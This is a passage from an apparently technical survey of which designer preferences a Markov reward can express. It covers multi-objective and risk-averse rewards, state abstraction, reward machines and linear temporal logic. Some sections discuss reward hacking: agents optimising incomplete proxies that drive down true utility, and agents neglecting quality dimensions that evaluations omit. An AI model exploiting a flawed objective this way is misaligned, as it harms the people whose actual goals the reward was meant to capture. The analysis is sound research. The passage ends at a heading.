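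In another experiment, Abel and colleagues used the procedure to design a reward for a 4-by-3 grid with a goal, a fire and a 35% chance of slipping sideways. The acceptable policies were very cautious, and under them an agent next to the fire aimed at a right angle to its route and relied on slips to make progress. A Q-learning agent with the designed reward soon learned one of these policies, while one with the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire settled on slightly different behaviour. Abel and colleagues attribute the fast learning to how much the designer had already put into the reward.

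### Several objectives

Designers often care about more than one thing and may not want to trade one off against another at a fixed rate. Skalse and Abate study agents that receive k separate rewards, with expected returns J₁ to J_k. A rule ranks all policies, including those that choose actions at random, by these k numbers. Their main result is that one Markov reward can reproduce the ranking only if some weighted sum of the separate rewards does so.

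The proof uses the visit vectors again. Suppose a single reward R, with expected return J, reproduces the ranking. Two policies with the same score on all k objectives must tie under R, because the ranking depends on nothing else. J and the k scores are all linear functions of the visit vector. The visit vectors also fill a solid region, so what holds for pairs of policies holds for every direction in which the visits can change: any change that leaves all k scores alone leaves J alone too. A linear function that stays constant whenever k others do must be a weighted combination of them, and so

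J(π) = w₁J₁(π) + … + w_kJ_k(π)

This resembles John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem about social welfare. If a group and its members all rank gambles by expected utility, and the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever every member is, then the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities.

The result excludes some preferences about how a robot divides its deliveries between two offices. At each step, the robot delivers one parcel, to the first office with probability p and otherwise to the second. With a discount factor of 0.9, the expected returns for the two offices are 10p and 10(1 − p). A designer who wants the worse-served office to do as well as possible will choose p = ½, which gives each office 5. No single reward can make p = ½ the only best policy, because a weighted sum of the two returns is linear in p, so it either peaks at p = 0 or p = 1 or is the same for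 every p.

Skalse and Abate apply the theorem to four rules.

| Rule | How it ranks policies | When one reward is enough |
|---|---|---|
| LexMax | By the first objective, with later objectives only breaking ties | All the rewards that matter rank policies the same way or in exactly opposite ways |
| MaxMin | By the lowest of the k scores | One score is never above the others, whatever the policy |
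| MaxSat | By the number of objectives that reach a threshold | Every threshold is one that all policies reach or none do |
| ConSat | By the second objective, once the first reaches a threshold | The two rewards agree, or the threshold makes no difference between policies |

The result for LexMax holds only if random policies are included. A finite MDP has finitely many deterministic policies, so there is a smallest non-zero difference between their scores on the first objective. With a large enough weight on that objective, even this difference outweighs any difference in the later objectives, and the weighted sum ranks every deterministic policy correctly. The scores of random policies can differ by arbitrarily small amounts, so no finite weight is large enough for all of them. The loss from using a single reward could be slight in practice, although the weight may have to be huge.

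Another approach is to use several rewards as constraints. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* counts a policy as acceptable if its return in each dimension reaches a minimum. This can express the two-state task in which the agent should use different actions in the two states. For example, action 1 can earn (0, 0) and action 2 can earn (1, −1), with minimums of 2 and −8 and a discount factor of 0.9. If the agent alternates between the states, the two acceptable policies earn about 4.7 and 5.3 in the first dimension and −4.7 and −5.3 in the second, so both meet the minimums. Always taking action 1 earns 0 in the first dimension, which is too low, and always taking action 2 earns −10 in the second, which is also too low.

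The paper proves that constraints of this kind can separate any acceptable deterministic policies from any unacceptable ones, provided that no acceptable policy has the same visit vector as an unacceptable one. The separation may require as many dimensions as there are unacceptable policies. The method can fail with random policies, because a policy satisfies the constraints whenever its visit vector is an average of acceptable ones. In the example above, an agent that tosses a coin in every state earns (5, −5) and passes both tests, though it takes the same action twice in a row half the time.

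### Risk and possibility

An agent that maximises expected reward will take an even chance of 11 points or nothing over a certain 5. Economists usually use a *concave* utility function, in which each extra unit is worth less than the one before, to describe people who prefer the certain 5. A designer might likewise look for a new reward whose return is a concave function of the old return.

Suppose an office manager values n cans at 1 − ½ⁿ, so that one can is worth 0.5 and two are worth 0.75. The manager prefers one can for certain to an even chance of two or none, which is worth only 0.375. Now let a robot have two chances to pick up a can, and let its state record which chance it is facing but not what it has picked up. As at the two junctions, an additive reward requires

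V(both) + V(neither) = V(first only) + V(second only)

The left side should be 0.75 and the right side should be 1, so no Markov reward matches the manager's values.

Skalse and Abate prove a much more general version. If the discount factor is at least 0.5 and two Markov rewards rank every sequence of states and actions in the same order, then one return is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. A Markov reward therefore cannot express the standard risk-averse utility functions of another reward's return. However, the theorem includes sequences that the environment makes impossible. In an environment where only one route leads to each state, a reward can produce any function of the original reward's return, because the whole history can be inferred from the state. Skalse and Abate accept this exception but object that such a reward requires detailed knowledge of the environment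 and would stop working in another one.

They also study *modal* tasks, which depend on what the agent could do as well as on what it does. One such task is to always be able to return to the start. Another is to never enter a state from which the agent could quickly reach an unsafe one. A designer might prefer this to a plain ban on unsafe states if the agent will train in a simulator that underestimates the danger. Methods that discourage side effects often have a similar form.

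A modal task creates no ideal-model gap in Krakovna and Kumar's sense, because a suitable reward exists in any one known environment. To specify that reward, however, the designer may have to list every state from which the start is reachable. Skalse and Abate consider this contrary to the purpose of reinforcement learning, in which agents are supposed to learn about environments they aren't given a description of.

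### When preferences do reduce to a reward

The positive results build on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. Under this theorem, preferences over gambles satisfy four axioms if and only if they rank gambles by the expected value of some utility function u. *Completeness* requires that every pair of gambles be ranked, with ties allowed. *Transitivity* rules out cycles. *Independence* requires that if A is better than B, a coin toss between A and C is better than the same toss between B and C. *Continuity* requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

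In reinforcement learning the outcomes are histories, so the theorem gives each history a number, u. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* points out that this makes the reward hypothesis true if the reward may depend on the whole past, because the designer can set the reward at each step to the change in u. For the reward to depend only on the latest step, the preferences must satisfy a further condition.

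In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) propose three conditions of increasing strength. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* adds a fourth, called temporal γ-indifference. In the table, t is the first step of a history and h is the rest.

| Condition added to the four axioms | What it requires | Resulting utility |
|---|---|---|
| Memorylessness | The past never changes which of two futures is better | r(t) + m(t)u(h), with m(t) above 0 |
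| Temporal γ-indifference | A first step shrinks the differences between all futures by the same factor | r(t) + γ(t)u(h), with γ(t) from 0 to 1 |
| Additivity | The past never changes how much better one future is than another | r(t) + u(h) |
| Path-obliviousness | Only the starting and final states matter | φ(final state) − φ(starting state) |

Chess satisfies path-obliviousness, because a win counts the same however the player achieves it, but figure skating does not. Additivity gives the ordinary undiscounted sum of rewards. Giving the run a fixed chance of ending after each step adds a constant discount. A 10% chance, for example, has the same effect as a γ of 0.9.

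Temporal γ-indifference is the least intuitive condition. Let A and B be two possible futures, and let t·A mean "first t, then A". The condition amounts to

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)]

When γ(t) = 1, the condition can be explained with a coin flip. Suppose the coin decides which of two jobs a robot does, and the robot has to recharge before one of them but not the other. The condition requires that the designer not care which job the recharging delays.

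Suppose a robot can deliver a hot lunch, worth 10, collect a can, worth 1, or do nothing, worth 0. If it waits first, the lunch goes cold and is worth only 5, but the can is still worth 1 and waiting on its own is worth 0. Waiting halves the difference in value between lunch and nothing, which requires a γ of 0.5 for the waiting step. It leaves the difference between the can and nothing unchanged, which requires a γ of 1. No single γ fits both comparisons, so no Markov reward can express these preferences if steps are described only as "wait", "deliver lunch" and "collect can". The preferences still satisfy the four original axioms as long as the designer ranks gambles by expected value.

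The two junctions also violate the condition, because the better second turn is whichever one matches the first. A factor of γ(t) can shrink the difference between two futures, but it can't reverse which future is better.

In these results the discount can vary from step to step, which makes more preferences expressible than a fixed discount does. For example, the office manager values n cans at 1 − ½ⁿ. A designer can express this by giving a reward of 0.5 for picking up a can, with a discount of ½ for that step and 1 for every other step. Two cans are then worth 0.5 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.75, as the manager wants. This doesn't contradict Skalse and Abate, who keep the discount fixed.

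When the designer and the agent are different parties, *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* lets the designer apply the discount before giving the reward, so the agent still receives a single number. The robot would get 0.5 for its first can, 0.25 for its second and 0.125 for its third. But these rewards depend on how many cans it has already collected, which its state does not record, so the reward is not Markov over the agent's own states.

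Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, had earlier derived a variable discount from seven axioms. This discount depends on the state and action and can exceed 1 for a while, as long as the future counts for less in the long run. Pitis also shows that an MDP with a fixed discount below 1 can match the true utility of the optimal policy, but its values for worse policies can differ from their true utilities. A fixed discount may therefore be good enough if the agent finds the optimal policy, but misleading otherwise.

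### Reasonable preferences or mistakes?

The axioms can be read as describing which goals a reward can express or as setting a standard that goals ought to meet. On the second reading, a preference that no reward can express is the designer's mistake, and some of the examples support this view.

No reward function over the given states can express a penalty on variance. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* describes an agent that first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between 0 and 1. If the penalty is large enough, the best policy is to choose the opposite of whatever came first, so that the total is always 1, and this requires memory. But a designer who subtracts three times the variance would also prefer a certain 0, which scores 0, to an even chance of 1 or 0, which scores 0.5 − 3 × 0.25 = −0.25, even though the gamble can't yield less than 0. This violates independence, because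 the same designer prefers a certain 1 to a certain 0 and so should prefer an even chance of 1 or 0 to a certain 0.

Constraints on averages cause a similar problem. Suppose a designer wants as many cans as possible, with at most half a breakage per run on average. A careful run collects 4 cans and breaks nothing, while a reckless run collects 10 and breaks one item. The careful run is better because the reckless one exceeds the limit. Now suppose a coin flip decides whether the robot does the run or stays idle. The careful option then averages 2 cans, while the reckless one averages 5 cans and half a breakage, which meets the limit and makes it the better choice. A designer who thinks recklessness is wrong would hardly prefer the reckless option just because of the coin flip. But the reversal makes sense for a designer who is spending a repair budget over thousands of runs.

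Lexicographic preferences violate continuity. If a designer ranks avoiding injuries strictly above cans, no number of cans can make up for even the smallest increase in the chance of an injury. Few people live by such a rule, and a robot that followed it would consider cans only when two policies carried exactly the same risk of injury. Some theorists still think these preferences are worth modelling. Hausner extended the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem in 1953 by dropping continuity, and *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) gives an axiomatic framework for lexicographic MDPs.

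The objection to completeness is that a designer may have no view on how much justice to give up for mercy, which is not the same as being indifferent. Abel and colleagues allow for this by accepting partial orderings, but any reward they construct still ranks every pair of policies, including pairs on which the designer has no view.

A designer may prefer one of two policies that differ only in what the robot would do in a corridor it never enters. People disagree about whether this preference makes sense because they disagree about what a goal is. If goals concern outcomes, as *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* assumes, the two policies are equally good because they lead to the same outcomes, and the preference is confused. But a designer who suspects that somebody will one day open the corridor has a good reason to care what the robot would do there.

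*Reward is enough*, by Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton (2021), argues that intelligence and its associated abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximization of reward". Much of the appeal of a single number is that an agent with many concerns still has to act. A driverless taxi must balance safety, punctuality and energy use every time it sets its speed. If it makes these trade-offs consistently enough to satisfy the four axioms, some utility function describes them all.

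Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022). According to Skalse and Abate, the paper uses qualitative arguments and evidence from biology to argue that agents with several rewards provide a better foundation for general intelligence, partly for reasons of feasibility and safety. Skalse and Abate's theorem strengthens part of the case. A single Markov reward fixes the rates of exchange between objectives, and no choice of rates can express a preference for a guaranteed minimum on each objective.

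The two positions conflict less than their titles suggest. Maximising some reward might be enough to produce every ability associated with intelligence, even if many designers' preferences match no reward. It could also be that every designer's preferences match some reward, but maximising reward isn't enough to produce all those abilities.

For the model specification, the hot lunch and the matching turns matter more than the disputed cases. Neither preference is irrational, and both satisfy the four original axioms if the designer ranks gambles by expected value. They fail only the additional condition, because the steps leave out something the designer cares about. Defenders of the reward hypothesis reply that the designer should add the missing information, and *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* cites later work by Abel and colleagues in which simply enlarging the state resolves the two-action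 example. This reply preserves the hypothesis by changing the MDP, so a designer who has to keep the given states still has an ideal-model gap.

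## What is lost when the state leaves out something the designer cares about?

In an MDP, the reward depends on the state, and the agent uses the state to choose actions. If the state leaves out a fact, the designer may be unable to reward the agent for responding to it, or the agent may be unable to respond. The robot with no vase in its state had both problems, but they can occur separately and need different fixes.

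Suppose a robot delivers parcels at night through one of two corridors. The designer values a trip through corridor A at 10 if nobody is sleeping nearby and at 2 if somebody is. A trip through corridor B is always worth 7. Somebody sleeps near A on a quarter of nights, and the robot can hear them. But the reward can depend only on the corridor.

### The best reward is an average

Let z be the full situation, including any sleepers, and let s be the part of it that the reward may depend on, here just the corridor. A least-squares fit picks the reward R that makes the average of (U*(z) − R(s))² as small as possible. The designer can choose a number for each s separately, and for any candidate number r,

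E[(U* − r)² | s] = Var(U* | s) + (E[U* | s] − r)²

The variance doesn't depend on r, and the other term is zero when r = E[U* | s]. So the best-fitting reward is the average of U* over the situations that share s, weighted by how often each one occurs in the data.

For corridor A this average is 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8, and for corridor B it is 7. The robot therefore takes A every night and earns 8 on average. A robot that switched to B whenever it heard a sleeper would earn 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 7 = 9.25, so the regret is 1.25 per trip.

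Here, no other reward over corridors reliably does better than the least-squares reward, which was useless at the two junctions. If B has the higher reward, the robot always takes B and earns 7. If the two corridors have the same reward, listening for sleepers is one of many optimal policies, but the robot has no reason to choose it.

Leaving a fact out of the state hurts the designer only if knowing it would have changed a decision, so the size of the fitting error is a poor guide to the regret. The variance of U* in corridor A is 12 whatever B is worth. If B were worth only 1, the regret would be zero, because A would be the better choice even on nights with a sleeper. The regret is highest, at 1.5, when B is worth 8.

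The average also depends on how common sleepers are. If sleepers start being present on half of nights, a trip through A is worth 6 on average, but the reward for it is still 8. The robot keeps taking A, although it would average 7 by taking B and 8.5 by choosing a corridor based on whether sleepers are present. The reward ranks the corridors wrongly whenever sleepers are present on more than three-eighths of nights. A reward that could depend on sleepers wouldn't need to change, because the values 10, 2 and 7 haven't changed.

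The fitted reward also depends on how the data was collected. Suppose the designer fits the reward to the trips of a night porter who uses A only when nobody is asleep there. Every trip through A in the data is worth 10, so the fitted reward for A is 10, however often people sleep there. Recording more of the porter's trips won't correct this error.

The derivation assumes that the designer values each trip separately, unlike at the two junctions, where the value depended on the whole run.

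### A robot that cannot detect sleepers

If the robot cannot sense sleepers, the best it can do is take A every night. The reward of 8 for A and 7 for B leads it to do so, so the regret is zero. The designer still gets 1.25 less per trip than with a robot that can sense sleepers, but this loss comes from the robot's limited sensing rather than from the reward.

| Average value of a trip | Robot can detect sleepers | Robot cannot detect sleepers |
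|---|---|---|
| Reward may depend on sleepers | 9.25 | 8 |
| Reward depends only on the corridor | 8 | 8 |

Starting from the bottom right, the designer has to add both a better reward and a sensor to get any improvement. But once conditions change, a better reward helps even a robot without a sensor. Suppose the designer works out the reward each morning from complaints, and sleepers start being present half the time. A robot that keeps learning will find that A now gives an average reward of 6 and switch to B. With the old reward over corridors, it would stay in A. If the missing fact is about the robot's own past, memory can replace a sensor.

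### When states can be merged safely

Leaving a fact out of the state merges all the states that differ only in that fact. Researchers call this *state abstraction*, and they often do it on purpose because the number of states grows very fast with the number of variables. For a robot that arranges objects, the number of states grows exponentially with the number of objects.

In *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, Li, Walsh and Littman (2006) gave a general framework for exact merging. One of their five types of abstraction merges states with the same rewards and transitions, and another merges states with the same *Q-values*. The Q-value Q*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. Under either rule, the best policy for the merged world is also optimal in the original one.

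*Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) gives the example of a grid with ten rows and four columns. The agent can move left, right or up, and it earns a reward only at the top. Moving sideways brings it no closer to the top, so all squares in a row have the same Q-values. Merging each row into one state reduces 40 states to ten without reducing the reward the agent can earn.

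The two kinds of night near corridor A fail this test, because taking A is worth 10 on one and 2 on the other. But the test is stricter than necessary. If B were worth 1, the robot should take A every night, so merging the two kinds would do no harm, yet they would still fail the test.

Few realistic states match exactly, so Abel and colleagues also allow merging when the Q-values for every action differ by at most ε. The reward for a merged state is a weighted average of its members' rewards, as in the least-squares fit, and they average the transition probabilities in the same way. With rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that the best policy for the merged world loses at most

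2ε / (1 − γ)²

from any starting state. The proof has three steps. Merging changes any Q-value by at most ε/(1 − γ). The action that looks best in a merged state may therefore be worth up to twice that much less than the truly best action. The agent can make such a mistake at every step, and adding up the discounted losses introduces another factor of 1/(1 − γ).

Checking Q-values requires knowing how to act optimally. Comparing rewards and transition probabilities doesn't, but if both match only to within ε, the guarantee is much weaker:

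2ε(1 + γ(|S| − 1)) / (1 − γ)³

where |S| is the number of original states. In the experiments γ was 0.95, so no policy could earn more than 20. The bound for Q-values then rules something out only if ε is below 0.025. In a world with 100 states, the bound for rewards and transitions requires an ε below about 0.000013.

The corridors are far outside this range. Dividing their values by 10 puts them between 0 and 1, which gives an ε of 0.8. For a single trip, γ is 0 and the bound is 1.6, which is more than the highest possible value. The actual loss on a night with a sleeper is 0.5. If a sleeper lowered A's value from 10 to only 9.5, the bound would be 0.1 and the actual loss would be zero.

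Merging states often loses less performance than the bounds allow, but the loss can rise suddenly. In a taxi simulation with 626 states, Abel and colleagues found that an ε between 0.02 and 0.025 reduced the number of states without any loss. Above that range, performance fell sharply, probably because merging had removed information the taxi needed to finish its job. In a randomly generated world, where many policies were nearly optimal, the loss grew smoothly. The researchers had first solved each original problem to choose which states to merge. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that exact merging often requires this step, which defeats its purpose.

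These guarantees cover only losses under the reward that the engineer used to decide which states to merge. If that reward counts only deliveries, sleepers don't affect any Q-value, and the engineer can leave them out of the state without losing a delivery. A designer who cares about sleep still loses 1.25 per trip. *State Abstractions for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* develops abstractions with guarantees over a distribution of tasks, but these would protect the sleepers only if sleep mattered in some of those tasks.

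### When the agent can use up what the reward omits

The corridor robot cannot influence where people sleep, and it can lose at most 5 on any trip. The loss can be far greater when an agent can sacrifice something the reward omits to get more of something the reward includes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study this case in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021).

In their model, the world has L attributes, and U* rises with each of them. Limited resources force trade-offs. A state s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with every attribute, and each attribute has a minimum value. The robot's proxy rises with each of J attributes, where J is less than L, and ignores the rest. The robot changes the world gradually until the proxy is as high as the resources allow. If there is no limit, the proxy keeps growing.

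If the robot settles in a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its minimum, because otherwise the robot could lower one of them a little and use the freed resources to raise a rewarded attribute. This may be harmless if the minimum is tolerable.

The main theorem gives conditions under which optimising a proxy that omits some attributes drives down U*. Suppose that, for every level u, the feasible states with U* of at least u form a compact set. Roughly, this means that any large enough change to the world is either impossible or brings U* below u. Then for any such proxy, any level u and any omitted attribute, the robot eventually drives U* down to u or below if the floor on that attribute is low enough. Conversely, if this happens for every such proxy, the sets must be compact.

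Because the set of states where U* is at least u is compact, some state in it has the highest proxy value. If the omitted attribute's floor is low enough, the robot can still lower that attribute from this state and gain proxy value, so the proxy's maximum must lie outside the set. A robot that optimises fully will therefore reach a state where U* is below u.

For example, let x be the amount of delivery work and y the amount of quiet, with x + y ≤ 0, and let

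U* = −e⁻ˣ − e⁻ʸ

Under U*, each extra unit of work (x) or quiet (y) is worth less than the one before. The world starts at x = y = 0, where U* is −2, and the robot maximises x. If quiet can fall no lower than −1, U* ends at about −3.1. With a floor of −3 it ends at about −20, and with a floor of −5 at about −148. If U* were x + y instead, each unit of work gained would make up for the unit of quiet lost, and U* would stay at 0 whatever the floor.

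Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a system that recommends content. U* is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four can total at most 100. Optimising any two of them, such as revenue and engagement quality, raises U* at first and then lowers it below its starting level. The damage is limited, though, because negative values also count towards the limit, so the system gains nothing by pushing diversity or well-being below zero. If the proxy is the sum of revenue and engagement quality, U* ends at 14.1, compared with 20 when all four are equal.

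The theorem also assumes that the proxy never changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyze the case where a person can revise it, under extra assumptions about the shapes of U* and C. A robot that wastes resources could do unlimited damage before the first revision, so the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. If the robot wastes nothing, the person can reward the attributes that currently add most to U* per unit of resource, and update the list before the robot has gone too far. This guarantees that U* rises until the leading attributes add equally to it per unit of resource. If the robot can also hold all omitted attributes constant, a proxy based on just two attributes at a time eventually reaches the best possible state. A partial reward is enough in principle, but the person has to know which attributes matter most at each stage.

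It is not known how often real systems meet the theorem's conditions. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) notes that most reported cases of agents exploiting flawed objectives have been benign, and that it is still unclear whether scenarios like this one are easy to avoid.

### Does a score with few dimensions always distort behaviour?

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares designers of AI systems to people who draft contracts, since both have to translate their goals into something they can implement. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) also draw on the economics of contracts. They claim to prove from five axioms that any optimised AI agent will put too little effort into the aspects of quality that its evaluation doesn't cover, whatever training method the designer uses.

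In their model, quality has N dimensions, and the evaluation covers only K of them. The agent divides a fixed budget of effort among the N dimensions, with diminishing returns in each. The designer gives dimension i a weight wᵢ. The agent's weight is λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ if the evaluation covers the dimension and (1 − λ)wᵢ if it does not, where rᵢ is the dimension's weight in the evaluation. The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, measures how far the evaluation, rather than the designer's objective, drives the agent's behaviour.

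Suppose a coding agent's tests cover speed but not readability. The designer cares equally about both, the weights w and r are all 1, λ is ½, and quality in each dimension is the square root of effort. The agent then gives speed a weight of 1 and readability a weight of ½, so it spends 80% of its effort on speed instead of the 50% the designer would want. Total quality falls by about 5% as a result.

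The argument is sound for cases like this one. Wang and Huang acknowledge that it is an instance of a 1991 result by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom about workers who neglect the tasks their employers find hard to measure.

But the claim is broader than the proof. The relevant axiom requires only that the evaluation have fewer dimensions than quality, and it explicitly allows the evaluation to take any form. The formula for the agent's weights adds a much stronger assumption, that the evaluation ignores N − K dimensions of quality. Suppose the tests instead return a single score equal to speed plus readability. K is still 1 and N is still 2, but an agent that maximises this score divides its effort equally, as the designer wants.

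Wang and Huang consider a similar objection and reply that a single score controls only one direction in the space of qualities, leaving the others uncontrolled. This is true, but when the score equals the designer's objective, changes that don't affect the score don't affect the objective either. The can robot's reward, for instance, is a single number that covers both cans and rescues. The distortion comes from leaving out a dimension, which can happen however many numbers the score contains. Akhbari (2026), in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, describes the result as being about dimensions that the signal omits, which is closer to what the proof supports.

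According to the theorem, when the evaluation omits a dimension, the agent's effort always differs from the ideal and the designer always loses. For this to hold, the ideal plan and the agent's plan must also both put some effort into every dimension. Otherwise, speed could matter so much that the ideal plan spends the whole budget on it. The agent would do the same, and the designer would lose nothing.

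Wang and Huang also propose a "distortion index", the agent's weight on a dimension divided by the designer's. They claim that if all dimensions have the same returns to effort, an index above 1 on a dimension the evaluation covers means the agent puts too much effort into it. But with a fixed budget, the division of effort depends only on relative weights. Suppose the designer's weights on three dimensions are 1, 1 and 0.1, the evaluation gives weights of 2 and 3 to the first two and ignores the third, and λ is again ½. The first dimension has an index of 1.5, but with the same square-root returns its share of effort falls from 50% to 36%, because the second dimension's weight rises more.

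The paper also argues that the problem grows worse as agents get more tools, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. If every tool and every pair adds one dimension of quality, 10 tools create 55 dimensions and 100 tools create 5,050. An evaluation that covers five dimensions per tool would cover 91% of them with 10 tools and 10% with 100. This makes it hard to write a separate check for each interaction, but a test of the finished work can respond to many interactions at once. The share of dimensions covered also does not measure how much the uncovered ones matter.

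Wang and Huang suggest experiments but report none. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining programs that learn a reward from human judgements, turns their theory into a practical check but uses a different formula. The user lists the dimensions of quality and labels each test with the ones it targets, and the library reports how thinly the tests cover each dimension. If no test targets honesty, honesty gets the worst possible score. This can expose gaps in a set of tests, but the formula uses only the labels, so a reward that penalised every lie would get the same warning as one that ignored lies.

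## What does a more expressive formalism cost?

The robot at the two junctions needs a reward for its second turn that depends on its first turn, which no reward over the given states can provide. A designer can instead choose a formalism that lets the objective depend on history. Reward machines and linear temporal logic are two of the best known. Both can express preferences that a Markov reward cannot, but the agent may then need more memory, more experience, or facts about its environment that it cannot learn.

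### Reward machines

A *reward machine*, which Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced in 2018, is a reward function with a small memory. It has a finite set of memory states, including a starting state. After each step, one rule sets the reward and another updates the memory. Both can use the current memory state and the latest transition. An ordinary Markov reward is a reward machine with a single memory state.

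The following machine rewards the two-junction robot for matching its turns.

| Memory state | Robot turns | Reward | Next memory state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Left | 0 | First turn left |
| Start | Right | 0 | First turn right |
| First turn left | Left | 1 | Finished |
| First turn left | Right | 0 | Finished |
| First turn right | Left | 0 | Finished |
| First turn right | Right | 1 | Finished |

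LL and RR earn 1 while LR and RL earn nothing, so the machine reproduces U* on every run.

The robot may need access to the memory too. For instance, if the first junction is slippery, a policy without memory will match its turns only half the time, even with this reward. Engineers therefore usually let the agent see both the environment state and the memory state. The reward is Markov over these pairs, so standard algorithms such as Q-learning work on them. With n environment states and m memory states, there are up to n × m pairs to learn about.

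This can leave the robot with far fewer cases to learn than recording everything. Suppose there are 21 junctions and the designer wants the last turn to match the first. A robot that remembers every turn can arrive at the last junction with any of 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 histories, and it has to learn what to do after each one. A machine that stores only the first turn needs three memory states up to that point: no turn yet, left, and right. The robot then has two cases to learn at the last junction.

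The saving depends on the preference. If there were 40 junctions and the designer wanted the last 20 turns to repeat the first 20 in order, the machine would need 1,048,576 memory states at the halfway point, one for each possible sequence of turns, because each sequence requires a different second half. If the designer wanted equal numbers of left and right turns on runs of any length, no finite machine would be enough, because the difference between the two counts can grow without limit.

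A small machine can sometimes closely approximate what the designer wants. The office manager values n cans at 1 − ½ⁿ, and matching that exactly would take a machine that never stops counting. But a machine that stops counting and giving reward after ten cans needs only 11 memory states, and its total reward is never off by more than 0.001.

The designer still has to know which part of the past matters. Memory also doesn't help if the past contains no information about what is missing, such as the vase that the parcel robot's state leaves out.

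### Linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) replaces the reward with a formula that is true or false of a whole run. Amir Pnueli proposed it in 1977 as a way to check computer programs. The designer starts with basic statements that are true or false at each step, such as "the robot is turning left", and combines them into formulas with *and* (∧), *or* (∨), *not* (¬) and four operators for time.

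| Formula | When it is true |
|---|---|
| X a | a is true at the next step |
| G a | a is true at every step from now on |
| F a | a is true now or at some later step |
| a U b | b becomes true eventually, and a stays true until then |

A designer who wants the parcel delivered and the vase left whole can write

G ¬broken ∧ F delivered

and the two-junction task becomes

(left ∧ X left) ∨ (¬left ∧ X ¬left)

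*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) shows that some standard control problems have short specifications in LTL. Balancing a pole on a cart is G up, driving a car to the top of a hill is F goal, and swinging a pendulum upright and keeping it there is F G up.

The agent tries to maximise the probability that the formula is true. All runs that satisfy the formula count equally, so a delivery after ten steps is worth no more than one after ten thousand. The state must also determine whether each basic statement in the formula is true, so the designer cannot use "broken" if the state does not record the vase.

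LTL needs memory as well. Most learning methods first convert the formula into an automaton, which has memory states much like those of a reward machine, and then combine the automaton with the environment (Shao, 2025, *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*). Short formulas often need only a few memory states, but in the worst case the number grows doubly exponentially with formula length.

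### Comparing 17 formalisms

*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares 17 formalisms for stating an objective and determines, for every pair, whether each can express the other. Formalism X can express formalism Y if, in every environment, X can produce every ranking of policies that Y can. The policies may be random, but they depend only on the current state.

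Many of the pairs turn out to be incomparable. Reward machines and LTL, for example, can each produce rankings that the other cannot.

LTL cannot strictly rank three deterministic policies in a deterministic environment. Each policy produces a single run, and the formula is either true or false of that run, so the policy's value can only be 1 or 0. Suppose a robot can take a short, a medium or a long route to the same office. A Markov reward can give the routes values of 2, 1 and 0, but any LTL formula gives at least two of them the same value.

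Reward machines have a different limit, because their discounted returns change smoothly as the policy changes. Suppose a guard robot leaves its room with probability q at each step and can never come back. Under the formula G inside, the policy with q = 0 has a value of 1 and all others have a value of 0, because a robot with any fixed chance of leaving at each step will eventually leave. If a reward machine gave every policy with q above 0 the same return, it would have to give the policy with q = 0 that return too, since q can be as close to 0 as we like. So no reward machine can rank q = 0 first and all the others equal.

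A designer may not want this ranking. A robot with q at one in a million stays in the room for a million steps on average, but the formula G inside ranks it no higher than a robot with q at ½. If training can't bring q to exactly zero, the formula gives no reason to prefer a smaller q.

The *limit-average* objective is the average reward per step as the run grows without bound, so it is unaffected by anything that happens only near the beginning. A robot that smashes a vase on its first step and then works perfectly has the same long-run average as one that never smashes anything. Both LTL and a discounted Markov reward can distinguish the two.

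Other formalisms apply a function to the ordinary return, and that function can act on the average over runs. A designer can then ask for at least a 50% chance of a particular run without preferring a higher chance. No function that scores individual runs can express this, because if one run scores higher than the others, increasing its probability is always better.

The function can also act on each run's return before averaging. Subramani and colleagues prove that this lets the designer assign any score to each possible run. The proof uses rewards that give each run a different return, so the return identifies the run. At the two junctions, for example, the designer can give a reward of 1 for a right turn and 0 for a left turn, with a discount factor of 0.1. The four returns are 0 for LL, 0.1 for LR, 1 for RL and 1.1 for RR. A function that maps 0 and 1.1 to 1, and the other two to 0, reproduces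 U*.

This solves the task in theory, but it is hard to use. A higher return is no longer better, so the robot can't learn from the individual rewards in the usual way. With 21 junctions, the last turn would change the return by only 10⁻²⁰, and the function would have to respond to that difference.

A similar problem affects objectives that combine several reward functions. Subramani and colleagues show that an arbitrary function of several expected returns can express any objective that depends on how often a policy makes each transition. But their construction uses a separate reward function for every combination of state, action and next state, which comes to 40,000 in a world with 100 states and four actions.

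The most expressive of the 17 formalisms is a ranked list of all policies, which expresses everything by definition, but writing that list requires already knowing which policy is best.

### Are reward machines weaker than LTL?

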